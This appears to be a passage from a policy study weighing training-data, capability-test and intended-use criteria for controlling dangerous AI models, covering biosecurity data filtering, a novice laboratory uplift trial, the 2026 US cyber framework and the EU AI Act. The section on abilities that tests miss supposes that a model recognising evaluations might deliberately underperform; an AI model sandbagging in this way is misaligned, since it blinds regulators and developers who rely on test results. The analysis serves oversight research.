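The levels could slow the response to a new disease. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a sympathetic commentary from the University of Virginia, applies the levels to early 2020. Scientists published the first genome of the new coronavirus on 10 January, and within weeks laboratories around the world were studying how it attached to human cells. Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of this work might have fallen under level 3 or 4.

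The proposal allows for this by lifting restrictions on data about a virus that is causing a serious outbreak. But in January 2020 nobody knew how serious the outbreak would become, and the decision would have fallen to a panel that might not yet have met. The commentary therefore calls for an exception that takes effect quickly, without waiting for a committee. An automatic exception would help vaccine designers but would also release the most sensitive data about a new virus before anyone knew how dangerous the virus was.

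An outbreak exception would also be hard to reverse, because restoring the restriction does little to limit access once scientists around the world have downloaded the data. Each large outbreak would therefore permanently remove from the control some data on viruses already known to spread among people.

According to the National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), the main option for developers who want to leave out hazardous data is to exclude large swaths of data, whereas the most competitive models learn from everything available. This objection has less force against the graded levels than against a ban on training with viral data, because approved researchers could still use the restricted data. The Cognitive Revolution's *Bioinfohazards* reports an estimate that the scheme would restrict only about 1 per cent of biological data. That percentage is a poor measure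 of the burden on virologists, because it could include a large part of their data.

The proposal also leaves existing data alone. Jassi Pannu, a Johns Hopkins biosecurity researcher who helped write it, told Axios (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026) that legitimate researchers should have access to such data, but that nobody should post it where downloads are anonymous. This advice comes too late for data already online. The control would mainly affect data from future experiments, so its value depends on how much more dangerous a model would be if trained on that data than on data anyone can already download.

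### Does withholding data withhold the ability?

Evo 2 provides some of the best evidence that the type of training data matters. Its developers left out viruses that infect eukaryotes, a group that includes all animals and plants, to "preempt the use of Evo for the development of bioweapons" (Euronews, 2026). The model was poor at predicting how mutations affect viruses that infect humans. *The time window before biological AI spreads* adds that the exclusion made Evo 2 worse at modelling the sequences of those viruses. The developers of ESM3, a protein model, left out viral proteins, and the model did noticeably worse on tests related to viruses.

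These exclusions spared most of biology, but they removed useful knowledge about viruses along with the dangerous knowledge. A vaccine designer, for example, also wants to know how a human virus might mutate. The Cognitive Revolution is therefore too generous when it describes the exclusions as weakening dangerous abilities while leaving desirable ones intact.

People can partly restore an excluded ability after a model is released. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, reports that filtering training data is not enough by itself to prevent this.

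The most thorough filtering experiments have used text. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes several language models trained from scratch on almost the same data, except that text about hazardous biology was removed from the data for some of them. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and was trained on 550 billion tokens. By the $6PD$ formula, training each one took about $2.3 \times 10^{22}$ operations, so these were small models even by the standards of 2025.

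The team listed terms common in papers on hazardous biology. A program flagged every document that contained at least two of them, about 8.4 per cent of the main training text. The strictest filter removed everything the program flagged. A milder version added a second check in the last part of training, using a small model to classify whether each flagged document was about the hazardous topics. This check cut the share of documents removed in that part from 9.4 to 5.0 per cent. The filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

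To measure the effect, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of fairly harmless knowledge related to biological weapons. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46 per cent, against 25 per cent for random guessing. They therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and also made a version in which a model couldn't compare the options. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance, but they did as well as the unfiltered model on tests of unrelated knowledge.

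Methods that suppress knowledge after training scored about as well as filtering at first, but they were easier to undo. In earlier studies, most failed within a few hundred steps of further training. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text that the filter had removed. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that this is a small amount in absolute terms, since anyone who can run such an attack can cheaply run it for longer. They expect finding good data to be harder. The public test and its accompanying documents cost more than $200,000 to produce, and truly hazardous material would probably be harder to assemble. If they are right, filtering training data and restricting access to hazardous data support each other, because a model that lacks some knowledge takes longer to acquire it when the relevant data are scarce.

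The filtered models could still use hazardous information in their prompts, and they performed well on a test of 1,000 questions that each came with a relevant passage. A filtered model that can search the web might therefore find much of what its developer left out of its training data. O'Brien and colleagues reply that the user could have searched without the model. That is a fair answer for a weak model, but a strong one could also explain the material and combine it with other sources, which a novice couldn't do alone.

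These experiments show that filtering can keep a small model from learning particular facts, but not that it would keep a frontier model from helping with a weapon. The models had no training as chatbots or agents, and the test measured knowledge rather than practical skill. A much larger model might also infer some of the missing facts from the ordinary biology left in its training data.

### Outside biology

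Filtering training data has worked less well against bad behaviour than against specialised knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues discuss two studies in which models trained without toxic and harmful text were sometimes easier to trick into harmful answers than models trained on unfiltered data. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge from a small part of the training data, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or a willingness to help with harmful requests.

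If so, cybersecurity is a poor candidate for a boundary based on training data. A model learns to break into software largely from the same material that teaches it to write and repair software. Someone who understands why a program crashes on an unusually long password already knows part of how to attack it. A developer could leave out published attack programs, but the model would still read ordinary code, manuals and the corrections that programmers publish when they fix a flaw. Removing all of that would make it useless as a programming assistant. Biden's order reflected this difficulty. Its provisional test for models that could aid cyberattacks, as published in the Federal Register, uses training compute and the size of the computing cluster and doesn't mention any type of data.

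Chemistry is somewhere in between. Moulange and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers combined a model that generates molecules with one that predicts toxicity. Together, the models rediscovered known nerve agents and generated new compounds that the second model rated as equally toxic. Toxicity data can be separated from other training data, but drug companies need them to avoid poisoning patients, so restricting them could make medicines less safe.

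Even in biology, a criterion based on sequence data covers only some of the danger. Pannu told Axios that her concern was models trained on DNA, not ordinary versions of ChatGPT or Claude. Toner worries most about a chatbot that helps a novice grow smallpox, which could have learned what it needs from textbooks and scientific papers without training on any genomes. The sequence criterion is therefore better suited to preventing experts from designing new pathogens. A legislature that wants to address both hazards needs another criterion for chatbots.

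### Administering and evading a data line

A developer chooses its training data before training starts, so it can tell early whether a rule based on that data applies, as it can with compute. This is harder for outsiders to tell. By 2025 several leading companies had mentioned filtering hazardous material out of their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none had explained precisely what they removed, how much they removed, or how they checked the result. According to the European Commission, the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content and keep more detailed records for regulators. These duties probably wouldn't apply to a specialised genome model, because it wouldn't count as general-purpose.

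Controlling access to the data avoids some of this difficulty, because a database can record who downloaded what. But these controls rely on scientists to classify their work honestly. If the board applied stricter rules above a certain quantity of data, a laboratory could avoid them by publishing its results in smaller batches, much as French firms stop hiring at 49 employees to avoid rules that start at 50. Hidden marks in a dataset might reveal where a leaked copy came from, but Bloomfield and colleagues say it is still hard to make marks that survive editing and laboratory work.

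The control is easiest to circumvent from abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues say their scheme can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules, since open data cross borders freely. Governments and companies also hold private data, and *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that outsiders can't easily tell what a model trained on this private data could do. Generating new data is slow and expensive for a lone terrorist but routine for a state laboratory. If state programmes are the first to misuse design tools, as Moulange and colleagues expected, a data control would do least to stop them.

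When the target is a fixed capability, a boundary based on the type of training data has a clear advantage over one based on compute, because it doesn't need to be adjusted every year. Measurements of what makes a virus spread stay hazardous even as chips become cheaper. The boundary weakens only if models can gain the capability without the restricted data, or if the data leak.

### From pathogen data to biological data

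The main risk is that a control on pathogen data grows into one on biological data in general. The 2023 order was broad from the start, since it counted sequences from every living thing. That did little harm because the order only required reports, but a later government could have attached heavier duties to the same definition. The graded levels start much narrower, but level 1 still includes viruses that infect only plants or fish, because a model might learn from them how viruses in general work.

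The same reasoning could extend the boundary further. Suppose researchers find that a model can learn to predict human viruses from animal genomes and from viruses that infect bacteria, neither of which was excluded from Evo 2's training data. A board that wanted to keep the original ability scarce would then have good reason to restrict those data too. Each restriction would fit the board's mandate, but eventually people who study bacteria or breed cattle would need approval for work that has nothing to do with weapons. Otherwise, the board would have to keep the boundary where it was and accept that it no longer contained the hazard.

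New institutions would make this easier, because once the government has paid for secure computing and trained committees, adding another type of data costs little, as in Volokh's example of the street cameras. Data controls have already been proposed for other purposes. In *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, Judd (2026) proposes a managed-access framework for American biotechnology, meant for data on human populations, crops and livestock as well as pathogens. Its aims include innovation and global competitiveness, and the memo isn't an attempt to widen a weapons control. But if the two systems shared staff and computers, a rule about pandemics could come to protect commercial secrets as well.

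Bloomfield and colleagues want narrow definitions and regular review, but review can widen a boundary as easily as narrow it. Their call for more experiments on leaving data out of training suggests a firmer safeguard. Congress could let the board restrict a type of data only after experiments showed that removing it clearly weakened a specified dangerous ability, and require the board to lift the restriction if that effect disappeared. This rule would stop the board from restricting crop or livestock data merely because they are valuable. It could still allow some extensions, since experiments might show that ordinary sequences teach a model about dangerous viruses.

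## Measured dangerous capabilities

A legislature could use tests of dangerous capabilities to decide which models a control covers. Of the five criteria, this one is closest to the hazard. It covers models that would be useful to a terrorist and leaves out those that wouldn't, regardless of their size, training data or compute. But dangerous capabilities are hard to measure. A developer can estimate training compute in minutes, whereas the largest public trial of whether AI helps novices produce a virus involved 153 people over eight weeks, and the result was inconclusive.

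### From a threat to a threshold

Testers start with a threat scenario, which specifies who the attacker is and what they are trying to do. An example is "someone with no laboratory training makes a known virus from its published genetic sequence." Unlike "AI helps terrorists," this is specific enough for a virologist to list the steps and pick out the ones that would defeat most beginners. The testers then turn those steps into tasks, with a harmless virus in place of a dangerous one.

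A model's score depends partly on elicitation, the effort testers make to draw out its full ability. A developer may train a chatbot to refuse questions about viruses, so testers usually ask for a version without that safeguard. They may also reword the question, give the model software tools, let it reason for longer or train it on similar tasks. Any of these can raise the score. If a law specified the tasks but not the elicitation, whoever ran the test could greatly influence the result.

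The last step is to choose the score at which the control applies, which depends on how much harm a given improvement would cause. Suppose $N$ people a year attempt an attack, each has a chance $p$ of succeeding without AI, and a model multiplies that chance by $r$. The model then adds

$$N p (r-1)$$

successful attacks a year. With 100 attempts and a one-in-1,000 chance, a model that doubles the chance adds one attack every ten years. Nobody knows $N$ or $p$ for biological weapons, so experts who agree about what a model can do may still disagree about where to put the threshold.

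### Questions, agents and people

Question sets are the easiest tests to run, because a computer can mark the answers quickly and anyone with access to the model can repeat the test. Leading large language models (LLMs) already outperform experts on questions about planning experiments and working out why they failed, as Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. But experts write these questions in technical language that a beginner wouldn't know to use. A beginner may also fail to notice when an answer is wrong, or be unable to act on a correct one.

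An agent task gives the model a goal and the means to pursue it, such as a copy of a company's network and the software to attack it. Agent tasks suit cybersecurity well because testers can easily see whether the model got in, and breaking into the copy takes much the same skill as breaking into the original, although the copy may have no staff watching for intruders. In biology, an agent can design DNA fragments on a computer, but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

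A controlled trial measures uplift directly, by comparing people who have a model with people who don't. Some trials take place entirely on computers. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), ten people from subjects such as English and philosophy answered written and multiple-choice questions over two months. Another 47 people, who had scientific backgrounds and could program, worked on longer agent tasks, usually one each. This kind of trial can show whether novices can get knowledge from a model, but not whether they can do laboratory work such as keeping cells alive.

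### A laboratory trial of novices

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, tested the practical side in the summer of 2025. Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory techniques. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions. The other 76 used the internet with AI tools blocked.

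Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions. Three of their five tasks made up the core of the scenario: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a virus that isn't known to cause disease. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

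Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). The clearest sign that AI helped was in cell culture, where 68.8 per cent succeeded with it and 55.3 per cent without, though the difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The AI group also got further through the steps of most tasks. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they planned in advance.

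The trial was too small for tasks this hard. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks. At the rates they saw, they had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI users had particular trouble assembling DNA, because the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

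More practised users might have got more out of the same models, since two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture for a model to analyse. The models are also well over a year old now. On the other hand, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain materials secretly or combine the steps into one project. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. The result is better evidence about tests than about today's danger, because models that beat experts on question sets gave novices no clear help with the whole process.

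### Measurement error and the burden of proof

Even a well-designed test has random error. Suppose a control covers any model that succeeds on at least half of 100 tasks, and a model's true success rate is 52 per cent. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score is

$$\sqrt{100 \times 0.52 \times 0.48} \approx 5$$

tasks. The model will score below 50 about 31 per cent of the time, or nearly one time in three. With 1,000 tasks, it would do so about 10 per cent of the time. The error is larger if many of the tasks test the same skill, because each then adds less information. A developer could also exploit the error. If it commissioned three tests, each with 100 new tasks, and submitted only the lowest score, this model would escape the control about two times in three.

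The law therefore must specify who bears the burden of proof when a score is close to the threshold. If the developer has to rule out a true rate of 50 per cent with the usual 95 per cent confidence, the control applies to any model that scores 42 or more. If the regulator has to prove that the rate is above 50 per cent, the control applies only to models that score 59 or more. The table gives the chance that each rule would cover a model.

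| Model's true success rate | Plain line: covered at 50 or more | Developer must rule it out: covered at 42 or more | Regulator must prove it: covered at 59 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 3% | 38% | Under 1% |
| 45% | 18% | 76% | Under 1% |
| 50% | 54% | 96% | 4% |
| 55% | 87% | Over 99% | 24% |
| 60% | 98% | Over 99% | 62% |

In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to its new model, Claude Opus 4, without having established that the model met the threshold for them. Its policy required these safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3, for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models but could not rule it out in Claude Opus 4. The safeguards included filters that block a narrow range of questions about such weapons, as well as tighter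 security for the model's weights.

This burden of proof moves the boundary outwards by a distance that depends on the quality of the tests. A developer could clear a model that scored 41 per cent on a test of 100 tasks, or 47 per cent on a test of 1,000, so developers who want to avoid the safeguards have a reason to pay for better tests. If the regulator has to prove danger, developers have the opposite incentive, because a small, noisy test rarely proves anything. For example, if a control covered models that at least double a novice's chance of success, a regulator could not have relied on the Active Site trial, which could neither prove nor exclude a doubling.

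The drawback is that the control will cover some harmless models, and probably more over time. As models learn more biology, fewer developers will be able to rule the ability out with cheap question sets, and a start-up that can't afford a laboratory trial will fall under the control by default. Covering harmless models may be tolerable if developers only have to filter a few topics that most customers never ask about, but it would be much harder to justify if they had to withhold the model.

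Developers also set their own thresholds, evaluate their own models and decide what to do when a model reaches a threshold. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the first model to reach the company's highest threshold for cybersecurity risk, according to Axios' *Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines* (2026), and OpenAI had released it by early September. A company can still release a model that reaches its threshold, and outsiders can seldom check whether the safeguards are adequate.

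### The American order of June 2026

The main government attempt to use this criterion is President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Its tests concern only cyber abilities. Trump told several agencies to create a classified testing process and to decide how strong a model's cyber abilities must be before it counts as a "covered frontier model". After consulting other officials, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic spying and code-breaking service, decides which models are covered.

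A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still building qualifies as a covered model. If the model qualifies, the developer can give officials access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. Trump also told the Department of Homeland Security to help hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. Officials and developers can therefore use the designation to direct a new model to defenders during the adaptation buffer.

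All of this is voluntary. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) notes that an earlier draft asked for 90 days of access. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) credits the shorter period to David Sacks, an adviser to Trump. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for the clause that rules out licensing.

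Under that clause, nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence, but officials keep the powers they hold under other laws. Ten days later, the Commerce Department used its authority over exports to demand a licence for foreign access to two Anthropic models. Congress could prevent this by forbidding agencies from using a model's designation as grounds for any other restriction.

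### What August and September changed

CBS News reported in *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* that officials had finished the framework for developers by 3 August. They went over it with invited companies the next day but did not publish it. People briefed on those meetings told Axios (*Inside Trump's AI framework*, 2026) that a covered frontier model had to be closed-source and have "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks. The framework did not clearly define either term.

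These words change the trigger considerably. An NSA threshold could have been a fixed-capability target, set at one level of hacking skill. Requiring a model to be state-of-the-art makes the trigger a frontier target, so next year's ordinary models may escape review even if they can break into the same computers as this year's best. "National security risks" could also include biology, chemistry or something unrelated to weapons. Officials excluded open models, which nobody can recall after release. The trigger may therefore cover more kinds of risk while missing more of the models that pose them. It is unclear how the NSA's threshold fits with the new wording.

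The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. It was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed the range of models the framework covers among the questions still unsettled.

On 29 September Trump signed another order, which requires federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in official communications (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The same day he signed a one-page accord with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI and the president of OpenAI. The companies promised to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor to assess them, and create a board committee to review the findings. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber,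 Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that companies were already doing some of this or had promised to.

Neither the new order nor the accord, as reported, changed the trigger for controls. The order changes what officials call the technology, not how they test it. Under the accord, an auditor may find that a company's controls work as intended, but the reported terms don't specify how capable a model must be before any control applies. Trump called the accord "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as deliberately light-touch, with a vague reference to later laws or regulations. Any such rules would still need to define which models they cover.

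### Secrecy and gaming

Officials have good reasons to hide the test tasks. Secrecy makes it harder for a developer to train a model to fail them. It also prevents a model without the skill from scoring well because the answers were in its training data. Publishing detailed hacking tasks might also help attackers.

Officials have kept more than the tasks secret. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reports that the public and much of the industry don't know the thresholds, which models they cover, or who the trusted partners are. According to Axios, even the companies at the August briefing could not photograph the document and have been relying largely on memory.

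This especially weakens a voluntary scheme. Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reports that firms outside the briefings may decline a review because they know too little about it. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, told Semafor that he expected "something far more arbitrary and burdensome" than the Biden administration's approach. Officials also left most open-source developers out of the preview. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this favours the large companies that have read the rules.

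Officials could publish the abilities they test for and the level of skill that counts, and classify only the tasks. Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* suggests keeping the benchmarks classified but setting a public threshold, based on compute or capability, so that developers know whether to expect a review. The loss of secrecy seems small compared with the benefit of advance notice. A public threshold would give a dishonest developer a target, but it would still have to guess how its model would do on the hidden tasks.

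The June order lets a developer ask whether its model qualifies, but by the time there is a model to test, the developer has already spent much of the money. A published standard would help developers plan earlier and let outsiders judge whether officials treated rival companies alike. That is now harder to judge because officials have reportedly told the Commerce Department's testing unit, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause its public reports on models (Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, citing the Wall Street Journal).

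### Abilities that tests miss

A model that passes a hacking test can hack, but if it fails, the testers may have prompted it badly, and a more patient attacker may succeed. Sceptics conclude that tests give only a lower bound on ability. Testers can narrow the gap between measured and actual ability by giving skilled people good tools and plenty of time, and the regulator can set the threshold somewhat below the level it fears. The tests also measure only the model's ability, not the harm people will do with it. In Active Site's trial, novices got less out of the models than the models' scores on question sets suggested.

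Models that recognise tests are a more serious problem, because extra effort by the testers may not help. In November 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and reported in its system card, a published safety report, that the model showed more signs of knowing when it was being evaluated than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. Recognising a test doesn't prove that a model is hiding anything, but a model that can do so might score lower on purpose, either because its developer trained it to or because it learned in training that high scores lead to restrictions. The regulator would then have no way to tell the low score from real inability.

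Testers can make tasks look more like ordinary work, and they can train a copy of the model on similar tasks to see whether its score jumps. Trials with people may also give the model fewer clues that it is being tested, since a novice's questions about a dish of dying cells look much like any student's. None of these methods is guaranteed to work, so a regulator should give less weight to a low score from a model that often recognises tests. If the rule requires the developer to show that the model lacks the ability, such a model would stay covered until the developer found more convincing evidence.

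A model's capabilities can also increase after an accurate test if someone connects it to new software. Hong and colleagues mention Biomni Lab, a newer specialised biology system that makes far fewer errors in sequence analysis, one of the tasks on which the general models had given novices poor help. Brundage and colleagues recommend reviews after every major change or serious incident, along with continuous automated monitoring. A company can act fully on such a review only if the model runs on its own servers.

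### Time and cost

Active Site's trial took almost 24,000 hours of scheduled laboratory time. OpenAI released GPT-5 while the trial was under way, and the results came out six months after the last session. No regulator could test every model this way. LawAI, a legal research institute, recommends compute as an initial filter and regards capability tests as a promising complement. Quicker tests, such as question sets, could narrow the field further. If a model does badly on them even after strong elicitation, there is no need for a 153-person trial to find out whether it helps novices.

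The time limit matters as much as the money. The trial lasted 58 days, nearly twice the 30 days that the June order allows for government access. Even the 90 days in the earlier draft would have left only a month to recruit participants and analyse the results. Thirty days is more reasonable for testing hacking, since agent tasks can run day and night on many computers at once. If officials interpret "national security risks" to include biological weapons, they will have to rely on question sets or trials of earlier models, or ask for more time.

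Officials have reportedly encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible. Testing a nearly finished model gives a more accurate result than testing an early version, because later training could add untested abilities. But if the result is worrying, the company has little time to respond and a strong commercial reason to release the model anyway.

### Models nobody submits

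Testing can't detect dangerous capabilities in a model that its developer withholds from testers. Trump's AI framework covers only closed models whose developers volunteer, and it explicitly does not restrict open models after their release. Joseph Hoefer, who advises on AI at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", which are advanced open models from China that anyone can download (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

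A mandatory rule could cover American open models before release, and a regulator could test foreign ones after release, if only to warn defenders. But the number of models would keep growing. A capability threshold, like a boundary based on data, can stay fixed as training gets cheaper, but hundreds of small developers might then be able to train a model above it, and the regulator would no longer know which developers to check.

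A capability line therefore works best early, while only a few known companies can build models with the capability. A delay also helps defenders most at this stage, because no easy substitute exists. Once a comparable model is free to download, designating another one gives defenders little new information and does almost nothing to limit what attackers can do.

### A growing list of tests

A testing office can add abilities to its list at little extra cost, much as Volokh's town could add face recognition to its street cameras. The wording can also widen quickly, as it did from "advanced cyber capabilities" in June to "national security risks" in August. There is no evidence that officials have used the new phrase to cover anything trivial, but outsiders could hardly tell if they had.

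Some additions to the list would be justified. If models became able to help novices make a nerve agent, a control meant to prevent mass-casualty attacks should include that ability. But the list would go beyond that purpose if officials used the same process to examine models for political bias or for their value to a foreign competitor. Congress could guard against this by naming each ability and its threat scenario in the statute. It could also require a public explanation of how any new ability could lead to mass casualties, while allowing the test tasks to stay classified.

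Abilities should also come off the list. Testing whether a model can find a certain kind of software flaw is no longer useful once defenders have fixed that flaw everywhere that matters, or once anyone can download a model that finds it. But an office whose budget depends on its tests has little reason to retire one. If each listing expired unless Congress renewed it, officials would have to show that the ability was still both dangerous and scarce.

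## Intended use

A rule based on intended use depends on what people plan to do with a model, whereas a capability test measures what the model can do, whoever is using it. Under an intended-use rule, the same model may therefore fall under a control at one company but not at another.

The phrase "intended use" covers the seller's declared purpose, the buyer's actual use, and the individual user's aim. Suppose a software company sells a chatbot for customer service, and a recruitment agency buys it and uses it to rank job applicants. An employee of the agency then asks it for help with forging a reference, an aim that neither firm knew about.

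| What a rule may test | Where the evidence comes from | Rules that test it |
|---|---|---|
| The purpose the developer declares | Manuals, advertising, technical documents | The EU AI Act's high-risk category; American medical-device law |
| The use a deployer makes of the system | The deployer's records and decisions | Colorado's and California's rules on automated decisions |
| The aim of the person at the keyboard | Messages, purchases, testimony | Most criminal law; the purpose rule in the Chemical Weapons Convention |

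A deployer is a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority. The EU definition, which artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* reproduces, excludes personal, non-professional activity. Someone who uses an AI system at home to plan an attack alone may therefore not be a deployer.

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amends the AI Act, bans AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, and it applies different tests to developers and deployers. A developer breaks the ban by selling a system that is intended to produce this material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and whose design or capabilities make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result. A deployer breaks it only by using a system for the purpose of making the banned material.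 A photographer who retouches holiday pictures with an unsafe image generator therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator's developer does.

When these legislators were worried about misuse, they didn't rely on declared purpose alone. The clause on foreseeable images depends on what the system can do and how well its developer has protected it, regardless of what the developer wants.

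### The EU's list of high-risk uses

Under the European Commission's *Article 6*, the AI Act classes a system as high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside assessment before sale, or if its use is listed in an annex to the Act. The list covers eight areas, including education, employment, policing and access to essential services, but none concerns the design of weapons. The European Commission's *AI Act* gives software that sorts CVs or scores exams as examples, and explains that people can seldom find out whether such a system has treated them unfairly.

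A system's intended purpose is the use its provider (usually the developer) has in mind, as the provider describes it in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Misuse falls outside the intended purpose by definition, even when it is foreseeable.

A developer could try to escape the high-risk category by describing its system's purpose narrowly in the manual. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), however, everything the developer publishes about the system counts. If a developer presents its product as useful for almost anything and doesn't consistently exclude the high-risk uses listed in the EU AI Act, the product's purpose includes them. For example, a company whose advertisements show a recruiter ranking applicants with its system can't escape the category by excluding that use in its terms of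 service. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

Deployers can also bring a system into the high-risk category. A recruitment agency that turned a customer-service chatbot into a hiring tool would legally become its provider and take on a provider's duties. The original developer would then have to supply documents and technical access, unless it had clearly prohibited anyone from turning its product into a high-risk system. This exception gives every developer a reason to include such a prohibition, even if it doesn't expect customers to obey.

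A system on the list is exempt if it does only minor work, which means that it poses no significant risk and its developer intends it for one of four purposes: performing a narrow procedural task, improving work a person has already finished, spotting patterns in past decisions without replacing human review, or preparing for an assessment. Software that puts CVs into a standard format could qualify. The exemption never covers software that profiles people. Developers declare the exemption themselves, as the law firm Freshfields points out, but they have to document their reasoning and enter the system in an EU database. This gives outsiders a record of who has claimed the exemption, which the New York law that led to null compliance did not.

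The Commission can add uses to the list without a new act of Parliament. A new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the systems already listed. The Commission weighs eleven factors, including how easily the harm could be reversed, and it may never treat harm to health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. Either the Parliament or the Council can block an addition within three months, or six if one of them asks for more time. The Commission can also remove a use that no longer poses a significant risk, as long as overall protection doesn't fall.

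Under these limits, the Commission could add another kind of hiring software but probably not "designing a pathogen", which belongs to none of the eight areas. Legislators would have to amend the Act to add that.

### Models with no single purpose

In 2021, the Commission proposed to regulate AI by level of risk, and its draft of the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models. The Parliament and the Council added one, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. and Council of June 13, 2024*, a commentary on the final text, links the addition to the rapid spread of generative AI.

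A general-purpose model has no purpose narrow enough to classify. If its developer honestly described it as a tool for answering questions, a regulator could conclude that it was intended for every high-risk use listed in the EU AI Act or for none. The duties wouldn't fit either, because the developer doesn't know which vacancy a recruiter is trying to fill, and the recruiter can't inspect how the developer trained the model. The Act therefore regulates AI systems by the risk of their use and general-purpose models by their capabilities, with heavier duties for models that pose systemic risk.

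Tech Policy Press' *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move* suggests dealing with the recruiter's problem by having the developer hand over the model itself to the company that makes the decision. That company would then have the information it needs, and a regulator could apply all the requirements to it. This would make hiring and medical software easier to supervise. But it would put copies of capable models on many more computers, giving thieves more places to steal one from. The best arrangement for regulating ordinary uses may therefore be poor at preventing catastrophic misuse.

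The 2026 amendments postponed most of the rules that depend on use:

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Bans on eight practices, such as social scoring |
| August 2025 | Duties for developers of general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on systems that make abusive sexual material |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, previously due in August 2026 |
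| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, previously due in August 2027 |

One reason for the delay was that developers didn't yet have technical standards to follow. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published one of the standards for high-risk systems. A use-based law needs a description of good practice for each kind of product, which takes far longer to write than the single number and counting method that a training compute threshold needs.

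Companies could also game the delay. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a system already on the market before December 2027 is exempt from the duties for listed uses unless someone substantially modifies it later. The amending law uses the date when the first unit of that type went on sale, so a company could sell one copy in November 2027 and keep selling the same design for years. Only systems for public authorities face a final deadline, in August 2030.

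### Claims in American medical-device law

American regulators have much longer experience with declared purpose. US law treats a product as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, or for certain other purposes. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) infers this from labels, advertisements, what sales staff tell customers and how the company distributes the product. Two wristbands with the same sensor can therefore have different legal status. One advertised as a way to sleep better is probably a wellness product, while one advertised as a way to detect sleep apnoea is a medical device, and its maker may have to show the FDA that it works before selling it.

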